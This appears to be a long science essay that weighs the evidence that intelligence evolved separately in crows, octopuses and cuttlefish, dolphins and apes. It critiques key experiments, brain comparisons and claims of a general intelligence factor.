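# Independent evolution of intelligence in crows, octopuses, cetaceans and primates

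## What do crows and apes share, and did it evolve separately?

Several distantly related groups of animals show signs of intelligence, most familiarly crows, octopuses, dolphins and apes. Biologists credit at least some species in each group with complex cognition, meaning a flexible use of memory, inference and planning that goes beyond fixed responses and simple learned associations. The common view is that these abilities evolved separately rather than being inherited from one intelligent ancestor. If so, evolution may tend to produce intelligence, whereas a single origin would leave only one case to reason from.

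Species can resemble each other for different reasons. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, as in the forelimb bones of bats and birds. Convergent evolution is similarity that arose separately, in lineages whose common ancestor lacked the trait. Birds and insects both fly, but their last common ancestor (the most recent species from which both descend) had no wings, and their wings evolved from different body parts. Parallel evolution is also a separate origin, but from the same inherited structures. Bats and birds evolved flight independently, but in both groups the wing evolved from a forelimb they already had. Their wings are therefore homologous as forelimbs but not as wings, and something similar is true of brains.

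| Pair | Approximate time since the last common ancestor |
|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | 6 million years |
| Dolphins and apes | 94 million years |
| Birds and mammals (so crows and apes) | 300 to 320 million years |
| Octopuses and vertebrates | 550 to 600 million years |

Estimates of when birds and mammals last shared an ancestor vary slightly. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains 'in the fast lane'* (2026) gives more than 300 million years ago, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* gives 320 million, when the ancestor was a lizard-like animal. This long separation does not prove that crows and apes evolved their abilities independently, because both could have inherited them from that ancestor, as they did their backbones. Demonstrating separate origins requires evidence that crows and apes share the abilities and that the ancestor lacked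 them. Behavioural experiments help establish whether the abilities are shared, while brain comparisons mostly provide evidence about the ancestor.

### Four cognitive tools

Most later work starts from the proposal in *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) that great apes and corvids (the family of crows, ravens, jays, magpies and jackdaws) think with the same four cognitive tools.

| Tool | Meaning | Corvid example | Ape example |
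|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Grasping why an object or action has its effect | New Caledonian crows making and using tools | Chimpanzees using tools |
| Flexibility | Applying old knowledge to new situations | Jays adjusting their search to whether hidden food has rotted | Apes deceiving one another |
| Imagination | Picturing what is not in view | Ravens solving a new problem at the first attempt | Chimpanzees taking over a partner's role |
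| Prospection | Picturing future events | Jays moving food that a thief might take | Chimpanzees carrying stone tools |

Because corvid and ape brains look so different, Emery and Clayton described the evolution of intelligence in the two groups as convergent mental evolution with divergent brain evolution. They attribute the convergence to similar problems that corvids and apes had to solve, such as finding food that is scattered and spoils, and keeping track of relationships in large groups. By their fairly demanding standard, an animal "understands" something only if its reasoning goes beyond basic association and reinforcement.

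Some of their examples meet that standard better than others. For causal reasoning, they rely on Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent a piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food from a vertical tube. Wire was new to her, and they take this as a sign that she had some grasp of the mechanics. But wild New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs, and Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, note that young ones develop tool use much like that of wild birds even without a demonstration. An inherited inclination to make hooks could explain much of what Betty did. Rooks are probably better evidence, because they use and modify tools in captivity but are not known to use them in the wild.

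The evidence for imagination includes a test in which hand-raised ravens saw meat hanging on a string from a perch. To reach it, a bird had to pull up some string, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Some ravens managed it on the first trial. They also chose a string with meat on it over one with a stone, and did not try to fly off with the meat while it was still attached. Their success on the first trial rules out slow learning over many attempts, but does not entirely rule out learning within the attempt, because each pull brings the meat visibly closer and might reward the bird.

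### What a jay knows about its food stores

The best-designed experiments concern western scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. These jays readily store perishable food but will not eat it once it has gone bad. Clayton and her colleagues let them hide both a perishable and a durable food, then search after a short or long wait. The jays went for the perishable food after the short wait, but left it alone and searched for the durable food after the long one.

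A bird that remembered only where it had hidden food, or that always preferred one food, would search the same way after both delays. The jays had to combine what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Two follow-ups make it less likely that they were using the simpler rule of avoiding perishable food after a long delay. In one, jays told apart two stores of the same food made at different times, so they must have attached a time to each store. In the other, jays hid crickets and peanuts and only afterwards learned that crickets rot sooner than they had expected. When they were allowed to search, they switched to the peanuts. A label attached to the crickets at hiding could not produce that switch, so the birds must have applied new knowledge to an old memory. Emery and Clayton call this episodic-like memory. The "like" is there because jays can't tell us whether they relive the event.

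In the other experiment, in 2001, Emery and Clayton let hand-raised scrub jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched. Each bird later recovered its food in private. Jays that had stolen from other birds' stores moved their food to new places, but only if another jay had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not move their food to new places.

Because the birds recovered their food in private, they saw the same thing in both conditions. The sight of a rival therefore cannot have triggered the move, and the birds must have remembered whether they had been watched. Being watched is not a sufficient explanation, since the jays with no history of theft were watched too. Hunger is also a poor explanation, because moving food does not feed the bird. Emery and Clayton suggest that a former thief projects its own experience onto the watcher and expects to lose the food.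 They present this as a possibility raised by the experiment, which seems about right.

### How much of this is just learning?

A long-standing objection to all such work is that associative learning, in which an animal repeats actions that were rewarded, can produce behaviour that looks like thought. Emery and Clayton raise this objection themselves, conceding that nobody knows how much of the crows' tool use in the wild comes from conditioning, and that a jay hiding food behind a barrier may be following a simple rule such as "out of sight, out of mind".

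The theft experiment is harder to explain this way. Stealing brings a jay food, but it is not obvious why that reward should teach the bird to move its own stores. But a jay with a history of stealing may also differ from other jays in other ways. It may be warier of other birds, for example, and a bird that was on edge while hiding its food may hide it again later. The experiment compares jays with two different histories, so it cannot isolate which part of a jay's history leads it to move its food.

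A more general reply is that corvids can carry a rule over to new problems, which can still be called learning but is not the simple kind. When researchers gave corvids a series of choices to learn, the birds picked up the general strategy (stay with what wins, switch after a loss) instead of learning each problem afresh. Monkeys and apes do the same. Pigeons eventually succeeded too, but by learning each problem separately.

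The same objection can be raised about apes. In a classic study, chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to reach a hanging banana, apparently by insight, but critics attributed this to trial and error as well. Chimpanzees trained on one role in a joint task could take over the other role, which rhesus monkeys could not, but the chimpanzees also failed on the very first trial. If sceptical readings lower our estimate of crow intelligence, they lower our estimate of ape intelligence too, so the resemblance between the two still needs explaining.

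A more damaging result came from Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), including Clayton, who found little evidence that Eurasian jays respond to what a rival can see or what it wants to eat (*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*). Legg and Clayton (2014) had earlier reported that the jays hide their caches from onlookers (*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*). In a commentary, *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021) stated more strongly that the jays fail to take account of other jays' point of view and desires.

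Eurasian jays are a different species from western scrub jays, and hiding food out of a rival's sight is different from moving it afterwards, so the 2001 result still stands, though fewer other findings now support it. The experiments on perishable food do not depend on any of this, and the evidence that jays have a rich memory is much stronger than the evidence that they read minds.

### Ravens and apes on the same tests

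Isolated results do not show that corvids match apes, because each experiment has its own set-up and often tests only a few birds. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tried to address this by adapting for ravens a battery of tests that psychologists had first given to chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. They tested eight hand-raised ravens, in four pairs of siblings, on nine physical and six social tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. One raven stopped taking part during the second round.

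In one physical task, the experimenter hides a peanut in one of two closed cups and shakes one of them. A rattle means the peanut is inside, and silence means it must be in the other cup. In one social task, a person tries and fails to reach a cup behind a barrier, and the bird has to work out that this cup holds the food. The ape scores came from the earlier study, which had the largest sample of great apes in comparative psychology up to then, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The main comparison covers twelve tasks and 1,752 pairings of an animal with a task, which works out to 146 animals, or about 138 apes and eight ravens.

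The ravens did about as well as the apes at judging quantities and at reading the experimenter's intentions. They did slightly worse on causality and communication, though the confidence intervals for causality include no difference. They did clearly worse at keeping track of food as it moved. By the model's estimates, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly were about four and a half times a raven's, and an orangutan's were two and a half times a raven's. Pika and colleagues analysed gaze following, social learning and a task about the experimenter's attention separately, because a chance score can't be calculated for them, and found no significant difference between the species. The ravens scored about as well at four months as at sixteen.

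With only eight birds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two species are equal. Even the finding that the gap depends on the type of task is marginal (P = 0.059), though Pika and colleagues call it significant. The ravens' poor spatial scores are also odd, because ravens live by hiding and finding food. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the reward, but that explanation could fit almost any failure.

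The parrots' results are a better reason to distrust the battery. Four parrot species scored at chance across all the physical and social scales, although other research has found parrots to be very capable. The ravens' two experimenters had raised the ravens themselves, but the people who tested the parrots had not raised the parrots. So either these parrots are much less capable than other research suggests, or the battery partly measures how well an animal gets on with its testers.

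Pika and colleagues also take the ravens' similar scores on social and physical tasks as a sign of general intelligence, a single ability that improves performance on many unrelated kinds of problem. Group averages cannot establish this, because they don't show whether the individual birds that do well on one task also do well on the others.

Miller and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the worry about human testers. Fourteen New Caledonian crows watched a person hide food in a new place, and all of them failed a test that required searching there rather than in the old one. Psychologists call this mistake the A-not-B error and often attribute it to poor self-control. The researchers then trained one group of crows in self-control and another in following food in a human hand. Only the crows trained to follow hands improved on the test.

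Miller and colleagues, again including Clayton, maintain the 2004 conclusion that complex cognition arose convergently in birds. They add that as young corvids and parrots learn that hidden objects still exist, they pass through stages in broadly the same order as young primates and make A-not-B errors along the way. Dogs and cats do not make these errors and reliably reach only the second-to-last stage. The similar sequence is interesting evidence, but the shared errors are less so because they may show only that crows and young primates both have trouble following a human hand.

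The data are also limited. Miller and colleagues found 47 papers from 2005 to 2025 on how corvid cognition develops, with a median of 12 birds per paper. The papers cover 16 of the 139 corvid species, and 45% are about the common raven. There is more research on adult corvids, but "corvids" in this literature often means a few species that do well in captivity.

### Did the common ancestor already have it?

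If crows and apes do share these abilities, the family tree offers one argument that they evolved them separately rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. Pigeons are much more closely related to crows than apes are, yet pigeons learned by rote while corvids and apes found the rule. If the common ancestor had the ability, pigeons must have lost it, and presumably so did a great many other birds and mammals. It is simpler to suppose that the ability evolved twice. However, this argument relies on animals failing tests, and the parrots are a reason to be cautious about such failures.

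More direct evidence comes from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. In mammals it includes the neocortex, a six-layered outer sheet that neuroanatomists long regarded as necessary for advanced thought. Birds lack this sheet, and much of their pallium consists of a lumpier structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the circuits in this ridge resemble those of the neocortex, and in 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Some decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different areas of the pallium, and concluded that they evolved independently. The two camps argued for decades, partly because one studied adult circuits and the other studied embryos.

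Three studies in *Science* in February 2025, which Quanta Magazine reported together, clarified much of this. Two of them used single-cell RNA sequencing, which identifies cell types by their active genes. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed neurons through the embryonic development of chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits looked remarkably alike, but they had developed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the brain. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues compared the pallium of birds with that of lizards and mice, and also found similar circuits made of different neurons. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, differ, but the inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, are much the same in birds and mammals. In the third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to compare regulatory DNA, which controls when genes are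 active. They found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the stretches that influence how the neocortex or the ridge develops.

Specialists still disagree about whether the results support Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, said that Puelles was right, Onur Güntürkün thought that the results fit Karten better, and García-Moreno said that both were right. These views are less at odds than they sound. The circuits arose separately, but they did so in a pallium that both groups had inherited, with inhibitory neurons and some genetic controls that were also inherited. That is much closer to the wings of bats and birds than to the wings of birds and insects, so "parallel evolution" is arguably the better name for it.

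These studies examined chickens and mice, which are not known for planning ahead, so the findings explain the origin of brain structures that birds and mammals have in general. Crows and apes must each have enlarged and improved these structures much later, and they did so separately on almost any view of their common ancestor.

In 2004, Emery and Clayton stressed how different crow and ape brains were and said it was unclear what the differences implied. Newer work makes the brains look less different. Pika and colleagues cite work showing that the fine structure of the bird pallium resembles that of mammalian cortex, and that songbirds (including crows) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. These findings help explain how crows can do so much with such small brains.

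A study from October 2026 compares the two kinds of brain on a visual task. Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen trained two male carrion crows to watch a cloud of moving dots and peck left or right according to which way most of them were going. *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that the birds took about 235 milliseconds on average, roughly half the time that monkeys and humans have needed in this kind of task. According to the university's press release, idw's *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026), they were right nearly 100% of the time when the motion was clear and did better than chance when it was hard to see. However, the study tested only two crows, each with more than 100 training sessions, and telling left from right is much simpler than complex cognition. Nieder suggests that flying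 and pecking have made fast vision especially valuable to birds.

Schmidbauer and Nieder recorded from 248 neurons in a part of the crow's pallium that has a similar role to the prefrontal cortex in mammals. The signals for left and right began to differ about 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Activity then climbed, depending on how strong the evidence was, until it reached a fixed level and the bird pecked. This activity predicted the bird's choice even when the bird was wrong or the dots had no overall direction, so it reflected the decision and not only the image on the screen. Neurons in primates behave in much the same way.

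The conference abstract *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making* (Schmidbauer, 2026) calls these principles "conserved" across distantly related vertebrates. That word normally implies inheritance from a common ancestor, which the recordings cannot establish. Adding up noisy evidence until there is enough is a sensible way to make almost any decision, so two lineages could well have evolved it separately. Recordings from a lizard or a pigeon doing the same task would help to distinguish inheritance from separate evolution.

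## What do octopuses, whales and dolphins add?

Crows and apes both inherited a pallium, so even if they became intelligent separately, they did so with the same part of the brain. Octopuses started with far less. *The Mind of an Octopus*, an article adapted from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Other Minds* (2016), describes their last common ancestor with vertebrates as probably a flattened, worm-like animal. It may have had simple eyes and some neurons clustered at the front, but not much of a brain. Nearly everything that makes an octopus's brain large must therefore have evolved after the two lineages split, which makes the octopus the most independent case of evolved intelligence we have.

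Both lineages did, however, inherit neurons and light-sensitive cells from their common ancestor. Polger, in a review of *Other Minds*, adds that a cell's ability to respond differently because of past stimulation seems to be older than neurons. So the ancestor probably had the raw material for learning, even if it had little brain.

### From a lost shell to a large nervous system

Octopuses are cephalopods, a group of molluscs that also includes cuttlefish and squid. Their ancestors lived in shells, and Godfrey-Smith's explanation of their intelligence begins with the loss of the shell. Without one, a cephalopod was easier to eat, but it could move, feel and change shape in ways a shelled animal could not. An octopus has no hard parts except its beak, and can squeeze through a hole not much wider than its eye.

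This freedom makes the body harder to control. A human leg bends at a few joints, and their arrangement guides part of the movement of walking. An octopus arm can bend anywhere, so the nervous system has to control more of the movement. On this view, the difficulty of controlling such a body selected for larger and more complex nervous systems.

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, which puts it close to the range of dogs. More than half are in the arms, which together have nearly twice as many as the central brain. A single sucker may have 10,000, and a severed arm can still reach and grasp. In a 2011 experiment, Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues showed that the brain can also direct the arms. They built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to send one arm out of the water to reach food. The arm's chemical sensors were no help in the air, so the octopus had to steer by sight.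 Nearly all the animals learned to do this, though it took them a long time. The arm still felt its way along, so the octopus seems to choose the route by sight while the arm controls the details of the movement.

The shell argument is attractive because biologists often explain intelligence by long lives or complicated social lives, and octopuses have neither. Most live alone and die within about two years. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (July 2026) likewise favours an ecological explanation over a social one. But losing a shell can't be enough on its own, because slugs are molluscs that also lost their shells, and they did not become clever. The argument also explains arm control better than planning, since an animal might well need hundreds of millions of neurons to control eight boneless arms and still be unable to plan anything.

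Another candidate is unusually heavy RNA editing. O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018) report in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* that octopuses, cuttlefish and squid edit more than half of the RNA transcripts from which they make proteins, including many that matter for the nervous system. Nautiluses, the cephalopods that kept their outer shells, do not, so it is hard to tell whether losing the shell or editing RNA mattered more. A further candidate is the octopus's greatly enlarged family of genes for protocadherins, proteins important in the development of neurons. Biologists had previously seen that family enlarged only in vertebrates. In this case, at least, octopuses and vertebrates seem to have built on the same inherited genes.

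When Godfrey-Smith writes that evolution "built minds twice over", he is also making a claim about felt experience. He thinks that there may be something it feels like to be an octopus, and that feeling emerged gradually, so whether octopuses feel may not have a yes-or-no answer. This claim needs separate evidence from the claim about intelligence, because an octopus could solve problems well and feel nothing, or feel pain keenly and not be very intelligent. Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023), in *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, point out that researchers have no agreed behavioural marker of consciousness in animals. For intelligence, Godfrey-Smith's test is what the animals can do.

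### Stories and experiments

Octopuses owe much of their reputation for intelligence to stories from aquariums, where they raid neighbouring tanks for food at night. Godfrey-Smith is unimpressed by the raids, because a neighbouring tank is not so different from the next tide pool. He is more intrigued that octopuses in at least two aquariums learned to put out the lights by squirting water at the bulbs. At the University of Otago this became so expensive that the staff released the octopus. Octopuses can also learn to unscrew a jar, even from the inside, but only slowly.

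Such stories are weak evidence because people remember the night an octopus got out and forget the nights it pushed at the lid and failed. The stories also don't rule out simple learning. At the Seattle Aquarium, one keeper regularly fed eight giant Pacific octopuses and another, in the same uniform, touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks, all eight treated the two people differently. This is good evidence that octopuses can tell people apart, but simple associations are enough for an animal to prefer the person who feeds it.

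The best controlled experiments on cephalopod memory and self-control used cuttlefish. Alexandra Schnell describes how one of them began in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control like chimps and crows*. A cuttlefish called Franklin squirted Schnell in the mornings, when there were experiments to do, but never in the evenings, when Schnell only brought dinner. Schnell wondered whether Franklin was restraining herself, and designed a test of self-control.

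Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, offered each cuttlefish two foods in separate chambers. It could eat a piece of king prawn at once or wait for a live grass shrimp, which it preferred. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, and the longest delay each one tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. As the delays grew, they began to eat the prawn instead, so they seem to have weighed the wait against the reward. Chimpanzees, crows and parrots have waited for comparable times in similar tests.

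The cuttlefish then learned which of two markers, dark grey or white, led to food, and then had to learn the reverse. Those that had waited longest learned fastest. But six animals are very few for a correlation, and two more had refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*. Schnell told Live Science, in *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, that linking self-control to intelligence would require tests of other abilities, such as spatial memory.

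Schnell attributes the waiting to how cuttlefish feed, which also limits what the waiting proves. Cuttlefish spend long periods motionless and camouflaged, then come out briefly to feed, so they benefit from holding out for good prey. An animal that lives this way might be patient about food without being much good at planning in general.

The second experiment, reported in *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* (Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves, 2020), tested whether cuttlefish remember if they saw or smelled something. The researchers trained nine cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, a second panel after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. The animals needed 56 trials on average to learn this. The researchers then presented a crab by sight or smell, waited, and put only the first two panels in the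 tank. All nine chose correctly after one hour, and most did after three.

The cuttlefish failed when a shrimp replaced the crab. Five of the nine were right after one hour and three after three hours, which is what guessing would produce. Billard and colleagues concluded that the cuttlefish had probably learned about crabs in particular rather than a general difference between seeing and smelling. They repeated the experiment with six animals and varied the training, using fish, crabs and shrimp. These cuttlefish applied the rule to items they had not met before. All five that took the final test were right about another new item after a three-hour delay.

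Five cuttlefish guessing between two panels would all be right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a cuttlefish might choose its panel as soon as it sees or smells the item, then remember only that choice. Billard and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the delayed question unexpected, but five of the six animals had already faced delayed questions in the first experiment. The researchers also concede that a cuttlefish might choose whichever sensation feels more familiar, without recalling the event.

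In the training for *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, cuttlefish had to keep track of what they had eaten, where, and how long ago, because one food came back after an hour and a better one, in a different place, came back only after three. This closely resembles the test that scrub jays passed. Like people, cuttlefish can also misremember after seeing something misleading. In *False memories in cuttlefish*, they chose wrongly 50% of the time after seeing misleading information, compared with 20% without it.

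Much less is known about octopuses than about cuttlefish. In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) called experimental data on octopus cognition scarce. Schnell and Clayton's 2023 review cites work suggesting that octopuses remember the order of events but not how long ago they happened, which cuttlefish do remember. The review found no experimental evidence that any cephalopod takes another animal's point of view, and no direct test of whether cephalopods are aware of their own bodies. Mirror tests have been unsuccessful. Octopuses explore a mark on their skin, but they do so even without a mirror, presumably because they can feel or smell it. Nobody has yet tested whether cuttlefish can update an old memory with new information, as the jays did when they learned that crickets rot quickly.

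### How an octopus brain learns

The octopus's main centre for learning is the vertical lobe, which has about 25 million cells. In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) cut a tiny block of it into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the connections. About 1.8 million fibres bring in mainly visual information and spread it over some 22 million small cells, which converge on far fewer output cells.

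The insect mushroom body, a centre for learning, has a similar arrangement, and so does the mammalian cerebellum. The zoologist J. Z. Young also saw a resemblance to the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory. Spreading signals over many cells helps keep similar experiences distinct, so an animal can learn different things about each. In octopuses, as in mammals, using a connection between neurons can strengthen it for a long time.

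The details differ. A cell in the middle layer of a fly's mushroom body combines about six inputs, so it can respond to a particular mixture of smells. Each of the octopus's small cells has just one input, so it cannot represent a mixture by itself. Bidel and colleagues suggest that it acts more like a volume control for a single feature, and that bundles of neighbouring cells form the combinations. Signals in the octopus circuit also run almost entirely in one direction, without feedback loops. Finally, octopus connections strengthen without the NMDA receptor, a molecule involved in the textbook example of strengthening in the hippocampus, though some other hippocampal connections also strengthen without it.

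If octopuses and mammals arrived at this plan separately, there may be only a few good ways to build a brain that learns associations. But part of the resemblance to insects could be inherited. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe and the fly's mushroom body have similar patterns of active genes, and some biologists have suggested a common origin for such structures. The wiring also helps explain only a fairly simple kind of learning, such as avoiding a target after about ten bad experiences with it, and not how a cuttlefish remembers whether it saw or smelled a crab. According to Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, long-term memories are probably stored somewhere else.

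Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that comparisons of this sort can show a shared kind of thinking. They argue that thinking is inseparable from how an animal senses and moves, and that similar behaviour in an octopus and an ape may come from different processes. This is a fair reason not to assume that an octopus thinks like an ape. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that both can use memory flexibly, because that claim is about their behaviour.

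### Large brains in the sea

The behaviour of cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) looks much more like that of apes than octopus behaviour does, but cetaceans also had far more in common with apes to begin with. The neuroscientist Lori Marino has long argued that the two groups converged. Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, note that toothed whales and dolphins have the largest brains for their body size after humans. The earliest whales did not have such large brains, so cetaceans cannot have inherited them from an ancestor they shared with primates. The big increase in relative brain size came in early toothed whales, whose brains grew somewhat while their bodies shrank a good deal.

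One of the best dolphin experiments tested imitation. Two dolphins floated side by side, with a partition that let each see the other but not the other's trainer. One trainer signalled the first dolphin to perform an action, and the second trainer then told the other dolphin either to copy it or to do something else. Both dolphins could copy familiar and new actions. They later copied people, including people on a television screen, using their tails in place of human legs. A dolphin that merely tended to copy its neighbour would have done so even when told to do something else, and a fixed habit would not explain how the dolphins matched their tails to human legs.

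Marino and colleagues add that dolphins understand human pointing, follow the grammar of artificial gesture languages and form alliances of alliances in the wild. The list is impressive, but it includes only successes and comes from a paper written to rebut a critic. A fair comparison with apes would also include the tasks that apes pass and dolphins fail.

The critic was Paul Manger, who had proposed that the cetacean brain is large because it needs to keep warm. As Marino and colleagues describe his view, the oceans cooled at about the time toothed whales' brains grew, and the brains filled with heat-producing glia, the cells that surround and support neurons. Brain size would then not indicate intelligence, and Manger also held that there was no good evidence of complex cognition in cetaceans.

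Marino and colleagues reply that a high ratio of glia to neurons is normal in large mammalian brains, which need more support for fast communication over longer distances. They also argue that cold water should have favoured bigger bodies, which hold heat better, but toothed whales got smaller. This second argument is weaker because a smaller body loses heat faster. If toothed whales shrank for some other reason, they might have needed a warmer brain even more. The imitation experiment is evidence of intelligence whatever made the brain grow.

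Marino's group has weaker evidence for what did make cetacean brains grow. They conclude that cetaceans and primates converged largely because of similar social demands, but also allow that early toothed whales may have used their larger brains partly for echolocation, which seems to have evolved at about the same time. The social explanation is hard to test with fossils, which can preserve the shape of an ear but little evidence of alliances. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, concedes that nobody knows how much of the dolphin's cortex processes sound.

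She also addresses the objection that dolphins and apes, which both have mammalian brains, are not a real case of convergence. She argues that convergence comes in levels. The two groups started from the same kind of brain and enlarged it in different ways, yet ended up with similar abilities. The dolphin's neocortex is thinner and more folded than ours and lacks one of the usual six layers, and its frontal lobes are much less developed than a primate's.

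That is a good argument that the large brains evolved separately, but dolphins are still a less independent case than octopuses. Dolphins and apes both began with a neocortex and the genes that build one, so "parallel evolution" describes them better. Dolphins are evidence that high intelligence can evolve more than once from a mammal's brain, but not of how likely such a brain was to evolve in the first place.

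Marino's favourite example of different brains doing the same thing is the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to inspect a mark on its own body. Two bottlenose dolphins passed it. Because their frontal lobes are so unlike an ape's, she infers that self-recognition depends on something more general, perhaps brain size or how well connected the cortex is. But the psychologist who invented the test is convinced only that humans, chimpanzees and orangutans pass, and dolphins have no hands to touch the mark. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, have since passed versions of the test too. If those results are sound, passing does not require a large brain and may not require much intelligence.

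## Does evolution tend towards general intelligence?

Sharks are fish and dolphins descend from land mammals, but both have smooth, tapering bodies with fins. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, use this example to explain what it would mean for evolution to tend towards something. The shared body shape is an attractor, an outcome that lineages tend to reach from many different starting points. Lineages move towards an attractor under a selection pressure, a feature of the physical or social environment that makes some variants leave more offspring. Here the pressure comes from the drag of water on animals that need to swim fast. The attractor's basin is the range of starting points and conditions from which lineages end up there, in this case roughly "vertebrates that chase fish". Mussels live in the same water but don't chase prey,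 so they are outside the basin.

It is tempting to conclude from clever crows, octopuses and dolphins that general intelligence is an attractor too. That inference needs four things:

- The lineages started separately, without inheriting the ability or most of what makes it possible.
- A common selection pressure acted on them.
- They arrived at the same thing, one general ability rather than different bundles of skills.
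- The count includes lineages that had a similar opportunity and did not arrive.

Claims that evolution tends towards a particular body shape are easy to check, because physicists can explain independently why a streamlined body moves well through water. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so the evidence for a tendency towards it has to come from the animals.

### Is there one general ability?

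People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer general intelligence from this pattern. To look for it in animals, researchers give several tests to many members of one species and calculate the correlation, r, between each pair of tests (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They then find the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between individuals. If it captures enough, they call it a general factor, or *g*.

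How much is enough depends on the number of tests. Suppose there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r. Scale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. The best average then weights all the tests equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r, which is 1 for a test's own variation plus r for each of the other tests. Its share of the total is therefore:

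(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0 | Share if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

A single factor would capture 20% of the variation in five completely unrelated tests, so one that captures 36% is less impressive than it sounds. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often speak of *g* when one factor explains more than 30% of the variation, a threshold that three unrelated tests would pass. More careful researchers compare their factor with what random data would produce.

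The correlations between test scores are a better guide, and in animals they are low. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Five tests with that average correlation would yield a factor that explains about 35% of the variation in scores, but an animal's score on one test would predict only about 3% of the variation in another. They call their result relatively weak support for general intelligence, which seems fair.

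The true correlations could be higher than the measured ones, because short tests of distracted animals are noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlations. Traits other than intelligence could also raise them, since a bold or hungry animal may do better on every test without being cleverer. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until researchers validate it against other things that general intelligence should predict.

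Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, are more favourable, finding the studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they want more validation, particularly for primates. They describe the mind as a mix of skills that develop more or less automatically and skills that an animal learns until they become automatic. In a reply, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that a general factor is a statistical abstraction, not a trait, so it can't explain how thinking works or evolved.

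Results from animals less known for their intelligence suggest that Shuker and colleagues have a point. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a general structure in pigeons, which learned by rote where corvids found the rule. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reports a general factor even in honeybees, which accounted for 47% of the variation in three visual learning tasks and 52% in three tasks with smells. However, the effective sample sizes were only 29 and 21 bees, and the factor was almost the same as the score on the simplest task, learning which colour or smell brought sugar. The paper calls for replication and also cites pooled figures of 54.5% for rats and 45.9% for humans.

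These figures measure whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, not how intelligent a species is. A species can score high without being very intelligent, and rats score higher than humans. If bees have a general factor, early animals with nervous systems may have had one too. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues consider this possibility as well as repeated, separate evolution of the factor. A factor inherited from a common ancestor would be homologous, so it would not be evidence of an evolutionary attractor.

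The evidence on a general factor therefore gives little support to the argument that general intelligence is an evolutionary attractor. A better question is whether complex cognition evolves repeatedly. Crows and apes are clearer evidence of this than of a single underlying ability.

### What made large brains worth having?

A large brain uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest (Klotz 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*). Selection will therefore favour a large brain only if it brings a large benefit.

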